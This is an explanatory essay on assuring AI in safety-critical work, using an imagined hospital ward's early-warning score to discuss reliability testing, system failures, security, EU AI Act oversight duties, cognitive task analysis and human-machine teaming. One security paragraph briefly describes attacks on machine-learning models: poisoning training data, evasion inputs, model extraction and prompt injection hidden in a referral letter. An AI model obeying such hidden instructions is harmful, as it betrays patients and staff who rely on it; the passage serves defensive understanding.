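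Aircraft do reach this standard, because engineers have evidence beyond hours of operation without failure. They analyse the hazards, examine the design and check that the software does what the design requires and nothing harmful. If this work gives them strong prior confidence that there are no faults, n hours without failure can support a prediction of about 10n more. A new aircraft system expected to run safely for 100,000 hours in its first year would then need only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and each year's experience supports the prediction for the next.

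Bloomfield and Rushby think this approach can't yet be used for machine learning, because a model learns its behaviour from examples and nobody understands its inner workings well enough to argue that it has few faults. They recommend putting a guard around the model, ideally a simpler component that engineers can assure by conventional means. On the ward, a fixed rule could call the nurse whenever a patient's blood oxygen falls below a set level, whatever the model's score.

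Guards also have limits. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first detect them, which itself requires machine learning. A second AI model may also make the same mistakes as the first. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated, even between large models from different companies.

A hospital can tolerate a much higher failure rate in an early-warning score than the aircraft figure of one in a billion, because the score is only advisory and nurses and doctors catch some of what it misses. Testing may be feasible for a rate such as one in 1,000, but Bloomfield and Rushby list demanding conditions. The trials must be a random sample of real use, someone must be able to tell reliably whether each result was right, and the future must resemble the past. A hospital whose vendor updates the model twice a year will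 struggle to meet the last condition.

Headline measures of general AI ability require even less reliability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length it completes four times in five. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and the same chance of failing in each minute of work. Its 80 percent horizon is just under four hours, its 99 percent horizon about ten minutes and its 99.9 percent horizon about one minute. Real agents may not fail at a constant rate, but the calculation shows why an agent that can often do a day's work may not be reliable enough to adjust a pump unsupervised.

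### When every part works

The fourth premise goes from a claim about the model to a claim about the ward, which more testing of the model cannot support. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks or contains a mistake, from system failures, in which parts that meet their own requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. They cite Three Mile Island, the crash of Air France flight 447 and the banking collapse of 2008 as at least partly system failures. They say such failures often result from defining the system too narrowly, as only the mechanism and the people who work directly with it.

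The ward's lowered threshold was a small example of this. The software and phones worked and the nurses did their jobs, but the ward caught fewer patients.

Assurance work on AI has rarely examined the wider work system. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 demonstrator projects from a University of York programme on assuring autonomous systems. The projects included care robots, self-driving cars, unmanned ships, drones in mines and a fruit-picking robot. Only one, ASSIST, applied a method for understanding the wider work system. Its team was adapting an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service after a pilot in Copenhagen. The team observed and interviewed staff and used a model with six elements (people, tasks, tools, organisation, physical surroundings and external environment) to work out what the service would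 need before it could use the tool safely.

Other projects did consider people. Several consulted users or regulators, and a few used hazard analysis methods that look at interactions between parts. But some teams took "human-centred" to mean only that the technology affected people. One called its framework human-centred, though its main product was a neural network that predicted how a driver would take over from an automated car. A project on AI advice for treating sepsis built its safety case with a method for machine-learning components, and the reviewers thought several of its stages would have benefited from considering the work around the AI.

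The count of one in 22 is a little uncertain, because the reviewers judged the projects afterwards and favour the approach they found missing. It also depends on what they accepted as a method, since their table describes a medication management project as focused on the clinical system rather than the technology. Some projects, such as a study of fire detection on satellites, had narrow technical aims from the start and should not be faulted for lacking this approach. Still, the programme was devoted to assurance and had more reason than most to look at the whole system, so ordinary product development is unlikely to do better.

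### From protection to a safe ward

The argument from security has a similar shape:

1. Attackers cannot read, alter or block the software and its data.
2. So the software does what its designers intended.
3. What its designers intended is safe on the ward.
4. So care on the ward is safe.

Security specialists usually divide the first premise into three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the data, such as a patient's HIV status. Integrity means that nobody can alter data or software without authority, so a blood result on the screen is the one the laboratory sent. Availability means that the system works when people need it. An attacker who encrypts a hospital's records and demands a ransom takes away availability, even if the attacker never reads the records.

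Machine learning gives attackers more ways to compromise a system. They can poison a model by planting misleading examples in its training data, so that it learns, for instance, to give low scores to patients with a certain combination of readings. In an evasion attack, they leave the model intact but make small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer. They can also question a model repeatedly to extract private training data or copy the model. A conversational assistant is also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which it follows instructions hidden in text it reads, such as a referral letter. Ordinary access controls may not stop this, because the letter can arrive through a legitimate channel.

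Nobody can fully establish the first premise. The National Academies' *Cyber Hard Problems* (2025) reports that no metrics are sufficient to predict or verify how secure a system is. Organisations often hire experts to try to break in instead, but a failed attempt may reflect the experts' luck and skill more than the strength of the defences.

The three properties can also conflict. In the report's example, an attack on the mechanism that protects encrypted data can leave the owner unable to decrypt it. In a hospital, a screen that locks after two minutes protects patients' records but delays a nurse who needs the latest potassium result.

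The absence of an attacker does not show that software works as intended, because software can also fail by accident, for example after a change of units at the laboratory. What the designers intended may also be unsafe. At Three Mile Island, the valve light worked as designed and still misled the crew.

Cyber resilience partly answers these objections. *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles*, which Bodeau and Graubart (2017) wrote for the US research organisation MITRE, defines it as a system's capacity to prepare for attacks and other trouble, keep working through them, recover afterwards and change in response. Conventional security mainly tries to keep attackers out, whereas this approach assumes that a skilled and persistent attacker will get in. Designers should therefore limit how much each part has to trust the others, divide the system so that damage does not spread, and keep spare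 resources that differ enough that one attack can't disable them all.

The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, and the aim of cyber resilience is to keep the mission going. On a ward, the mission is patient care, so a cyber resilience plan has to cover what nurses do when they can no longer trust the scores. Adapting to a new kind of attack is closer to resilience than withstanding a known kind, which is robustness. Much of that adaptation depends on people whom a list of technical measures may omit.

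### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a security company, sent a faulty update to software that watches computers for signs of attack. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights, and hospitals postponed operations and went back to paper.

CrowdStrike's own analysis found that the update used 21 input fields, but the program that read it supplied only 20 values, so the program crashed when it tried to read memory outside its input data. Earlier updates of the same type had worked because they accepted any value in the 21st field. The tests did too, so they never checked what happened when an update required a specific value there.

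The software's protective purpose made the damage worse. It ran in the core of the operating system, where it could see attacks and resist attempts to switch it off, so its failure crashed the whole computer. Its updates also went out quickly and everywhere because new attacks spread quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't stay running long enough to receive a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

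The hospitals lost availability through a tool they had bought partly to protect it, though no attacker was involved and no data leaked. A hospital would probably have received credit in a security audit that morning for having the software installed. Spare computers didn't help if they ran the same software, which is why Bodeau and Graubart advise varying resources as well as duplicating them. *Cyber Hard Problems* warns that the parts of a large system may also depend on one another in ways that appear only when a disaster forces everything to restart at once.

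The outage shows that a security tool is another component with its own hazards, so the assurance case should examine those hazards as well as cite the tool as evidence. It doesn't show that hospitals would be safer without protective software. Attacks on hospitals are common and can last for weeks.

### What the law and official guidance ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets separate requirements for software performance and human oversight in "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers many uses in health, transport and infrastructure. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, where relevant, take measures against attacks such as data poisoning and evasion. Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them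 effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard that output and stop the system.

A vendor can collect most of the evidence for Article 15 by testing software. Article 14 is harder to satisfy with documentation because it concerns what people can do. A stop button and a good manual may meet its wording, but whether a nurse with seven patients can interpret a score correctly at three in the morning also depends on staffing, which the vendor doesn't control. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these provisions sets a standard for how well people and AI must perform together.

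Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. Both were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The ward's software would probably count as a medical device and fall under the later date.

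Aviation guidance is more explicit about who is in charge. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper, which Tan summarises, sorts AI applications into Level 1, assistance to a human, and Level 2, human-AI teaming. The levels are subdivided by which functions the AI takes over and how much authority the user keeps. Under this scheme, software that alerts a nurse would rank lower than an agent that shares decisions with her. The paper also sets out a "learning assurance" process for developing the model itself. A joint European and American standard for machine-learning components in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft when Tan wrote.

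The levels require an applicant to state how it has divided the work, which is an advantage over a general duty of oversight. But a person can have formal authority without being able to use it. Tan makes this point about engineering reviews, where a recorded human approval shows that someone had the right to accept the work but does not show that the work was correct.

### Would better models close the gap?

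An engineer might reply that these problems come from poor software, and that models are improving quickly. A good enough model would raise few false alarms, perform well on new patients and leave people few chances to make mistakes.

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, allows a partial test of this. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own patients. The model outperformed the first version at every site and threshold, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84. At a threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 percent of its alerts were correct. This was roughly double the first version's share, but most alerts were still false.

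MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, but only 20 percent of its alerts were correct, compared with 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85 and sepsis was more than three times as common. To catch 60 percent of cases, one site had to set its threshold at a score of 14 and another at 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results.

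At a prevalence of 2 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent, a model needs a specificity of about 98.2 percent for half of its alarms to be correct. Future models may reach that, but some of the uncertainty lies in the patients, since two people with the same readings at midnight may be in quite different states by morning.

Even a perfect detector would close only part of the gap. On an average night, the imaginary ward caught 53 percent of deteriorating patients. If the software flagged every deteriorating patient and staff still acted in time on 60 percent of true alerts, the ward would catch 60 percent. If staff acted in time on 90 percent, it would catch 90 percent. Better models would probably also lead staff to act on more alerts, because there would be fewer false alarms. But the size of that effect depends on factors that a test of the model doesn't measure: the number of nurses,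 the other alarms competing for their attention and whether a doctor comes when they call.

The hospital still needs evidence about performance, because staff can't act on an alert that never comes, and good teamwork can't make up for a score that is close to random. It also needs evidence about security, because test results describe the model as it was tested, with the data it received at the time. If an attacker or a careless update can change either without anyone noticing, the hospital no longer knows whether those results apply to the software on its nurses' phones.

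## Studying the work before designing the AI

Before writing any software, a development team can learn about a ward's staffing, its existing alarms and how quickly its doctors respond. A data-first team instead obtains several years of hospital records, looks for an outcome it can predict, trains a model and only then asks who on the ward could use it.

Human-centred design starts from the people who will use a system and the work they have to do. Designers study that work, involve users throughout development and test successive versions with them.

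### What people ask for and what the work demands

A design based on the demands of the work may differ from what people ask for. Night nurses might well ask for an AI assistant that writes their handover notes, if the notes take each of them 20 minutes. But while writing the notes, a nurse with seven patients may notice that one of them has been breathing a little faster at each check. Automating the notes would satisfy her preference, but a team that designs for the demands of the work will first find out how writing them helps her. It might then have the software fetch the readings and leave the judgement about each patient to her.

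In *A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Capture the Context of Decision Making*, Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon (2026) distinguish "cognitive pain points", where mental effort adds little to the result and software can take it over, from "cognitive value points", where thinking improves the result and software should support it. They warn that tools designed only to save effort may be easier to use but make overall performance worse.

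Users' preferences still matter, because people abandon tools they dislike and a complaint is often the first sign of a real fault. But users can't always tell which part of their effort is useful.

### An interview in four passes

Experts are often poor at describing their expertise in general terms. A nurse who is asked how she recognises a deteriorating patient may recite her training. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice, judge and decide. In one of them, the critical decision method, an interviewer asks about a real incident to avoid textbook answers. *Cognitive Engineering Toolkit* (Dominguez, Bonaceto and colleagues, 2020), a practical guide from MITRE, describes an interview that goes through the incident four times and takes 90 minutes to two hours or more.

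Suppose a team interviews an experienced nurse on the imaginary ward. In the first pass, the interviewer helps her choose an incident that tested her skill and required her to make important decisions. Routine cases are less useful because experts handle them almost automatically. She picks a night when a man recovering from pneumonia got worse, and tells the story briefly from beginning to end.

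In the second pass, they build a timeline of when her understanding changed or she made a decision. At 22:00 the patient's readings were normal and his score was 18. At 23:30 she noticed that he was unusually quiet. At midnight she counted 22 breaths a minute instead of his usual 16, and decided to check him every hour. At 01:30 she called the doctor, who asked for the score, heard that it was 24 and promised to come later. At 02:40 the patient's blood pressure fell, the score rose to 71 and the alert went off.

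In the third pass, the interviewer asks what she saw at each of these points, what she thought was happening and what she was trying to achieve. She explains that the patient had joked with her the night before but now answered in single words. She also mentions that she had written his breathing rates on paper and typed them in at 02:00. The score of 24 was therefore based on his breathing rate from 22:00.

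In the fourth pass, the interviewer asks "what if" questions that change details of the story. The interviewee says she would have thought the patient was tired if she had not looked after him the night before. With 12 patients, she would have given up the hourly checks. If the score had been 60 at 01:30, the doctor would have come straight away.

The interview reveals that an out-of-date score had delayed the doctor by more than an hour. The hospital's records would show an alert at 02:40 and a doctor at the bedside soon afterwards, so a team that started with the data might count the case as a success.

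The method relies on memory, and people who know how an incident ended may recall the warning signs as clearer than they were. The team can reduce this problem by comparing the nurse's account with the record and also interviewing the doctor. The team then collects the results of several interviews in a decision requirements table, which lists what makes each decision hard, which cues people use, how they manage now and what might help.

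### What emergency call handlers already do well

Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon used the critical decision method with four experienced call handlers at West Midlands Police in England. Each described one call in detail from start to finish. The researchers grouped the statements by phase of the work, drew a diagram of the whole process and checked it with the interviewees. A call handler talks to the caller and chooses a "log type", which determines which form to fill in and which questions to ask. The handler also checks the caller's history, grades the risk and passes the incident to dispatchers.

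The interviewees said that most emergencies are plain to hear, and one said that an experienced handler usually knows the grade within the first minute. AI that diagnosed emergencies would often tell handlers what they already knew, and handlers would still have to justify the decision.

Finding the caller turned out to be a better task to automate. When the location data are poor, handlers search several systems by hand while trying to support someone in distress. The search takes effort but little expertise, because all the handlers know which sources to consult. The researchers recommended automating it and letting the handler review the result.

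Choosing a log type is partly a pain point, because handlers struggle to remember the full list. One said "half the people in the room won't remember" the type for unlawful encampments. It is also partly a value point, because the choice takes judgement. A reported beating, for example, may be an assault or, if the attacker is a relative, a domestic incident. Software could list the likely types and leave the choice to the handler.

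The study stops at recommendations, so it can't show that the proposed tools would help. Its finding about emergencies also relies on the accounts of handlers, who remember the emergencies they recognised but may never hear about one they graded too low. Comparing past grades with what officers found on arrival would be a better test. Hepenstal and Lincoln-Gordon list help with less obvious emergencies among their five priorities, and they acknowledge that newer staff might gain more from AI than the people they interviewed. Their evidence supports building other tools before an emergency detector, but is too weak to rule one out.

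### Mapping the work

Interviews show how people coped with particular events. Cognitive work analysis models the purposes and constraints that apply to any way of doing the work, including ways nobody has tried. This makes it useful when introducing new technology, because the AI may change the current routine.

The framework has five phases, but Dominguez and colleagues note that analysts seldom use all five together. The framework doesn't prescribe how to collect the facts, so analysts can get them from interviews like the nurse's.

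The first phase, work domain analysis, describes the workplace at five levels, from its purpose down to its physical objects. This is the abstraction hierarchy. For the ward, it might look like this:

| Level | Question | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Why does the ward exist? | To help patients recover and get help in time to those who become worse |
| Abstract function | What must it protect and balance? | Early treatment, patients' sleep, nurses' time |
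| Generalised function | What has to happen, whoever does it? | Observing, judging risk, calling for help, handing over |
| Physical function | What can the people and equipment do? | A probe measures blood oxygen, and a phone carries an alert |
| Physical form | What is there, and where? | Probes, phones, beds, side rooms out of sight of the desk |

Readers can move up the table from any entry to see why it is there, and down to see how the ward achieves it. They can also find conflicts. For example, a data scientist might want readings every hour instead of every four hours, because more data would improve the predictions. At the second level, this conflicts with the need for sleep and nursing time, which also affect whether patients recover.

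The second phase, control task analysis, describes what people need to do in a given situation, usually with a diagram called a decision ladder. One side of the ladder goes up from a signal, such as an alert, to gathering information, working out the patient's condition, and choosing a goal. The other side goes down through planning to action. Experienced people often skip the upper steps. For example, a nurse who sees that a patient's lips are blue calls for help right away, and a design that forced her to open three screens first would slow her down.

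In the third phase, strategies analysis, analysts look at different ways of doing the same task. A junior doctor covering four wards might see patients in order of score, in order of how worried the nurses sound, or nearest first when things get busy. In the fourth phase, on social organisation and cooperation, analysts work out who does what and who needs to talk to whom. They also consider how to divide functions between people and machines, a question that human-machine teaming takes further.

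In the last phase, analysts identify the competence each task requires, using Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. Taking a pulse is a skill a nurse uses almost without thinking. A nurse who calls the doctor when the score passes 60 is following a rule. Working out why a patient's readings make no sense takes knowledge of how the body and the equipment work. An AI that handles the rule-based cases leaves people with more of the cases that require knowledge.

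The analysis can also shape the display. Ecological interface design aims to show the constraints of the work directly, so that people can see relationships they would otherwise have to calculate. At Three Mile Island, an ecological display would have plotted pressure and temperature on one graph with the boiling line marked, and the operators could have seen at a glance which side of the line the plant was on.

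*A Cognitive Engineering Approach to Transparency of Contrastivity of AI Algorithms* (Obolonkova, 2025) applies the idea to AI that analyses text. Its framework uses an abstraction hierarchy to link a model's low-level features and coefficients to the broader functions they serve. On the ward, this would mean relating a score to things nurses reason about, such as whether the patient is getting enough oxygen, instead of listing the model's 12 most influential variables. The framework is a conceptual proposal, and its value to a nurse on a night shift would need testing.

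### Four requirements for the ward

Analysis is useful to developers only if it ends in something they can build and check. Dominguez and colleagues recommend writing requirements as precise, testable statements of what the system "shall" do. The nurse's interview and the map of the ward suggest four:

1. The system shall show the age of the readings behind each score, and mark the score as out of date when a reading is overdue.
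2. The system shall let a nurse record a concern within a few seconds, and show it to the doctor beside the score, however low the score is.
3. The system shall show how far each reading has moved from the patient's own usual level.
4. If nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes, the system shall pass it to the charge nurse and show how many open alerts each nurse already has.

The first two come from the doctor's response at 01:30. The third would help a nurse who had not met the patient the night before. The last comes from the fourth phase of the work analysis, because the charge nurse assigns the work but the original design alerts only the bedside nurse. The time limits are guesses that the team would have to test with staff.

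A team that starts with the data might think of the third requirement, since a patient's usual readings could improve the model's predictions. It would have less reason to think of the others, which would hardly change the model's test scores but would affect how often staff act on a correct alert and how many patients they catch without an alert.

### Turning brittleness into requirements

These requirements assume that the model is working normally. In *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, Cummings (2023) argues that a team still writing requirements must also find out where the AI is likely to be brittle. If engineers overestimate what the AI can do, they create what Cummings calls a latent functionality gap. People then have to step in unexpectedly, perhaps without the time or means to do so, as in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona,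 in 2018.

Cummings lists 14 questions for developers to consider, including when, where and how the AI is brittle, which real-world conditions expose this brittleness, what new tasks the AI creates for people, and how time pressure affects their decisions. Working through these questions for one failure shows how developers can turn a weakness in the model into a requirement.

Suppose the hospital's laboratory computer goes down at night and the scores become unreliable. The ward's nurses now have to judge all 28 patients without a score. At five minutes each, this takes 140 minutes of nursing time. Four nurses need 35 minutes, but if two are off sick, the others need 70 minutes on top of their normal work. The system might therefore be required to warn the charge nurse as soon as blood results stop arriving, and to list the eight patients whose last complete scores showed the highest risk.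 Two nurses could see those eight in 20 minutes and then continue with the rest.

Cummings presents the list as a direction for research and gives no evidence that teams that follow it build safer systems. The list also works only for weaknesses that somebody can anticipate.

MITRE's *ELATE v1.2* (2024) is a more practical aid that lists 53 items in eight areas, from user requirements to maintenance. Each item has questions for the development team and examples drawn largely from interviews about trust in AI and a public database of AI incidents. The team writes down its answer, how it will know that it has dealt with the issue, and a deadline for doing so.

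Some questions concern current work, such as how users decide without AI and what information they rely on. Others concern whether the AI can be useful outside the laboratory. In one example, a programme's models performed well, but its sponsor cancelled it because real operations would never supply enough data for them. There are also questions about which measures of performance matter to users, what happens when a sensor or connection fails, and whether people will lose the skills they need in a crisis.

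One item is about how users will know that a silent system is working. It quotes a user of a detector that gave no output until it found something: "We thought it was broken because it never worked". On the ward, if a phone stays quiet until three in the morning, all the patients could be stable or the phone could have lost its connection. A small sign that the system last updated its scores four minutes ago would show that the phone is still connected.

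MITRE advises teams to include people with operational experience and to avoid marking items "not applicable" too quickly. The questions help a team decide what to find out, but a team could answer all 53 without visiting a ward, so it still has to go and ask the people who work there.

### A score built on nurses' attention

CONCERN, an early-warning system developed by researchers at Columbia University and partner hospitals, shows what can result from studying the work first. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (2021), by the same team, reports that nurses write down their worries throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at these notes. Nurses could put a coloured sheet on the front of a paper chart, but the electronic record had no equally visible signal.

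Nurses also find it hard to justify a concern when the vital signs haven't changed or a model hasn't reached its threshold, according to *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026). The imaginary nurse had the same trouble justifying a concern to the doctor at 01:30.

CONCERN therefore looks for signs of worry in what nurses do. Rossetti (2024), in *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*, gives two examples. A nurse may check a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires every six, or hold back a dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is already around 60 instead of the usual 90 or so. Every hour, the model uses the past 24 hours of records to predict deterioration in the next 24. The risk appears as green, yellow or red in the patient list that doctors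 and nurses already use, and they can open the score to see the factors behind it. The team developed the display through design sessions with users and tested it in simulations.

A year-long randomised trial compared CONCERN with usual care across 60,893 hospital encounters, about half of them with the system, in 74 clinical units of two American health systems. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%* reports that patients had a 35.6 percent lower risk of death, 11.2 percent shorter stays and a 7.5 percent lower risk of sepsis with CONCERN.

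However, patients monitored with CONCERN were about 25 percent more likely to go to intensive care, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unanticipated transfers to intensive care among the harms the system should reduce. The increase may well be part of how the system saved lives, if staff moved patients while treatment could still help. A hospital without spare intensive-care beds might therefore not get the same benefit.

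The trial compared the system with usual care, so it can't show how a system built on vital signs alone would have done with the same display, training and support from hospital leaders. Adding a third group with such a system would show whether using the nurses' behaviour improved the results. It still wouldn't show that studying the work is a better way to design, because a team that started from the data might have found the same patterns in the records. Testing that would require several pairs of teams to build systems for similar wards, with one team in each pair starting from the work and the other from the data.

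The trial also had more ordinary limits. Staff knew whether they had the system, according to the copy of the trial's registration at Veeva, and this may have changed how closely they watched their patients. Many patients moved between units during their stay, so the researchers had to drop a planned analysis by unit and compare individual hospital encounters instead. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a published correction to the trial, and anyone relying on the exact figures should check them against it.

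Yin and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of systems for detecting deterioration outside intensive care, and found no clear effect of predictive models on deaths. The odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, but the plausible range was 0.61 to 2.31, which is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. Their analysis of deaths pooled six trials with 13,716 observations, too few to have included CONCERN, possibly because they excluded results from survival analysis, the method planned for deaths in CONCERN. CONCERN's result is promising, but it is unusual among trials of predictive models and other hospitals have yet to repeat it.

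The design is also likely to be weak when a ward is short-staffed, because the model can detect nurses' worry only if they have time to act on it. If two nurses were off sick one night, the others would probably drop the extra checks first, and a patient nobody had time to check might look like one nobody was worried about. A team following Cummings would write a requirement for such nights, for example that the system take staffing into account or warn that its scores are less reliable.

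### Cost, small samples and changing work

A developer may object that this work takes too long. Six two-hour interviews produce 12 hours of recordings, and Dominguez and colleagues allow four to six hours to transcribe each hour, or 48 to 72 hours in total. Several people then need another week or two to produce a decision requirements table. A full cognitive work analysis of a complex workplace takes several researchers three months to a year and requires considerable expertise.

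Teams can reduce the work involved. Automatic transcription now saves much of the typing, careful notes can replace recordings, and a ward may need only the first and fourth phases of the work analysis. It is less clear whether the remaining work is worth the expense. Dominguez and colleagues worked on Hallmark, a US military programme that developed tools for commanding space operations. They concluded that an early model of how the operators worked would have helped the programme choose suppliers, train people and fit the tools together. But they promote these methods and were judging with hindsight. The expense is easiest to justify where a wrong design can kill someone, and hard to justify for a tool that people can easily check or do without.

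Small samples are a more serious problem than practitioners sometimes admit. The usual defence is that interviews are meant to discover what kinds of difficulty exist, and a team doesn't need hundreds of people for that. This is true of common difficulties. If a share p of staff have met a problem and would mention it, the chance that at least one of n interviewees brings it up is

1 − (1 − p)^n

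A team that interviews four people has a 94 percent chance of hearing about a problem known to half the staff, but only a 34 percent chance if a tenth of them know about it. Raising the latter to 90 percent would take 22 interviews. These figures assume that people's experiences are independent, but colleagues in one police force share the same training and equipment. Rare events matter most in high-risk work, so a team should choose interviewees who have been through unusual incidents, and search incident reports as well.

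The hardest objection is that the new AI will change the work the team has studied. A nurse who can describe how she watched her patients last year still can't say how she will watch them once a score appears beside every name. Dominguez and colleagues suggest describing the planned system to staff and asking how they would use it. Their answers are guesses, so it is safer to have staff try a rough version in a simulated ward and watch what they do.

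This problem is acute for CONCERN because its model depends on how nurses record their work, and nurses who see its scores may start recording differently. Its developers planned to release a new version every three months, but Rossetti reports that an interim check at the first site showed no need for updates, so the same version ran throughout the trial. That is reassuring about the model's accuracy during the trial, but it doesn't show whether nurses had begun to look less closely at patients marked green, or whether they would after five years.

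A hospital can use its first study as a baseline. Six months after switching on the scores, it could interview a few nurses again and compare how often they check low-scoring patients with how often they checked similar patients before.

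## Principles of human-machine teaming

Studying a ward shows designers what has to happen there, but they still have to decide what the software should do and what to leave to people. For a long time, engineers treated this as a matter of dividing tasks between the two. Human-machine teaming, which means designing systems so that people and machines coordinate on tasks in which each depends on the other, grew partly out of dissatisfaction with that approach.

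### Dividing up the tasks

Engineers call the division of tasks between people and machines function allocation. Its best-known tool is a list that the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published in 1951. According to the list, people are better at recognising patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, while machines are better at responding quickly, repeating routine work and doing many things at once. Under this approach, each task goes to whichever does it better. On a hospital ward, for example, software would calculate patients' scores and nurses would decide what they mean.

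Designers still need to know what each side does well. But the list treats ability as fixed, when in practice it depends on the situation. A nurse may be better than software at noticing that a patient has become confused, but not while she is behind a curtain with someone else. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings*, by Neelam Naikar and colleagues, distinguishes functional capabilities, which change with circumstances, from the intrinsic ones on the list. The list also assigns each task to only one side, so it leaves out tasks that both sides do together or pass back and forth.

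A later approach treats automation as a matter of degree. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting alone and ignoring the person. The middle levels matter most for the ward. When a patient's score jumps, software at level 4 suggests calling the rapid response team. At level 5, it makes the call if the nurse approves. At level 6, it gives her a limited time to veto the call, and at level 7 it makes the call and then tells her. In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues distinguished four stages of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The ward's software might be highly automated in the first two stages and barely automated in the last.

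The levels gave researchers a common scale, and experiments using it showed that people who only supervise automation have trouble noticing its faults, understanding them and stepping in effectively. The scale works less well as a guide to design. At level 6, for example, a nurse may have 60 seconds to veto a call, but she can't do so while holding a falling patient with both arms.

Several levels also assume that the machine can produce usable options and that people can judge them. Naikar and colleagues cite a study of military transport scheduling in which the machine's options were usually out of date because circumstances or the commander's priorities had changed. In chess and Go, grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. Moving further up the scale solves neither problem, because a machine that produces bad options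 should not carry them out unsupervised.

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the scale's level descriptions more seriously than expected (Shneiderman, 2020, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*).

### Why a machine is not a substitute

When a machine takes over part of a person's work, the remaining work changes. The list and the levels both suggest that it stays the same, an assumption Sidney Dekker and David Woods criticized in 2002. People are left with whatever the machine can't do, and they must also watch the machine, which demands long periods of vigilance that people are poor at. They also have to coordinate with it. Like the users of Woods's imaginary consultant, they supply its data and check its answers, and they may have to explain those answers to others.

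Some invented figures show how this can use up the time saved. Before the ward had its software, the nurses worked out a simpler warning score by hand, which took two minutes per patient. With 28 patients and three rounds of readings in a 12-hour night, this came to 168 minutes. The software calculates scores instantly, but it also sends 24 alerts a night, many of them repeats, and a nurse needs five minutes to check and record each one. Doctors also phone six times a night to ask about scores, and each call takes seven minutes. This new work takes 162 minutes, so the ward saves six minutes a night.

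The new work is also harder to fit in. Nurses could do the sums while they took the readings, but alerts and calls interrupt them. The software may still be worth having, because some of those checks will catch a patient in trouble, but it will not save a hospital 168 minutes of nursing time.

Shneiderman quotes a law from the roboticist Robin Murphy that any robotic system will turn out less autonomous than planned, and that this will create or worsen a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people responsible for the problem. The two parts are probably connected, because designers who expect a machine to work alone have little reason to build in ways for people to help it, so people have to improvise when it needs help.

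### Letting responsibilities shift

Naikar and colleagues propose that designers stop fixing in advance who does what. Their model is human teams in unstable situations. In field studies of healthcare, emergency services, transport control and the military, researchers saw people step in and out of one another's roles as needed, sometimes without specific training. On US Navy aircraft carriers, the organization shifts from a rigid formal hierarchy to flatter, informal arrangements without anyone planning or ordering the change.

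A hypothetical ambulance control room shows how AI could fit into such a team. One caller has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. The software sends the nearest ambulance with first-aid staff to the broken leg and the nearest crew trained in resuscitation to the heart attack. This may be good enough on a busy night, but on a quieter one the dispatcher notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there, so that the first-aid crew can help until the other arrives. If a chemical accident then injures hundreds of people, the dispatchers can concentrate on the burns victims while the software keeps assigning ambulances to ordinary calls, taking the dispatchers' decisions into account.

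In adaptive automation, designers specify beforehand when a task passes from a person to a machine. In Naikar's approach, they instead work out who could do each task and support all of those possibilities. The charge nurse, a nurse from the next bay and the rapid response team could all take over an alert on the ward, so each would need to be able to open it and see who else was dealing with it. Otherwise, this flexibility could be dangerous, because each might assume that one of the others had gone to the patient.

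The approach has more support as a description of good human teams than as a way of designing AI. Naikar and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated the use of cognitive work analysis to design self-organising human-AI systems. However, they have used parts of it to design military teams, and other researchers have used parts of it to specify requirements for collaborative automation.

### What coordination requires

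If responsibilities can shift between people and machines, each needs enough information about the other, and enough influence over the other, to shift them safely. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) says that designers must build in observability and directability from the beginning. It includes seeing what a machine will do next under observability, but later work usually treats this separately as predictability.

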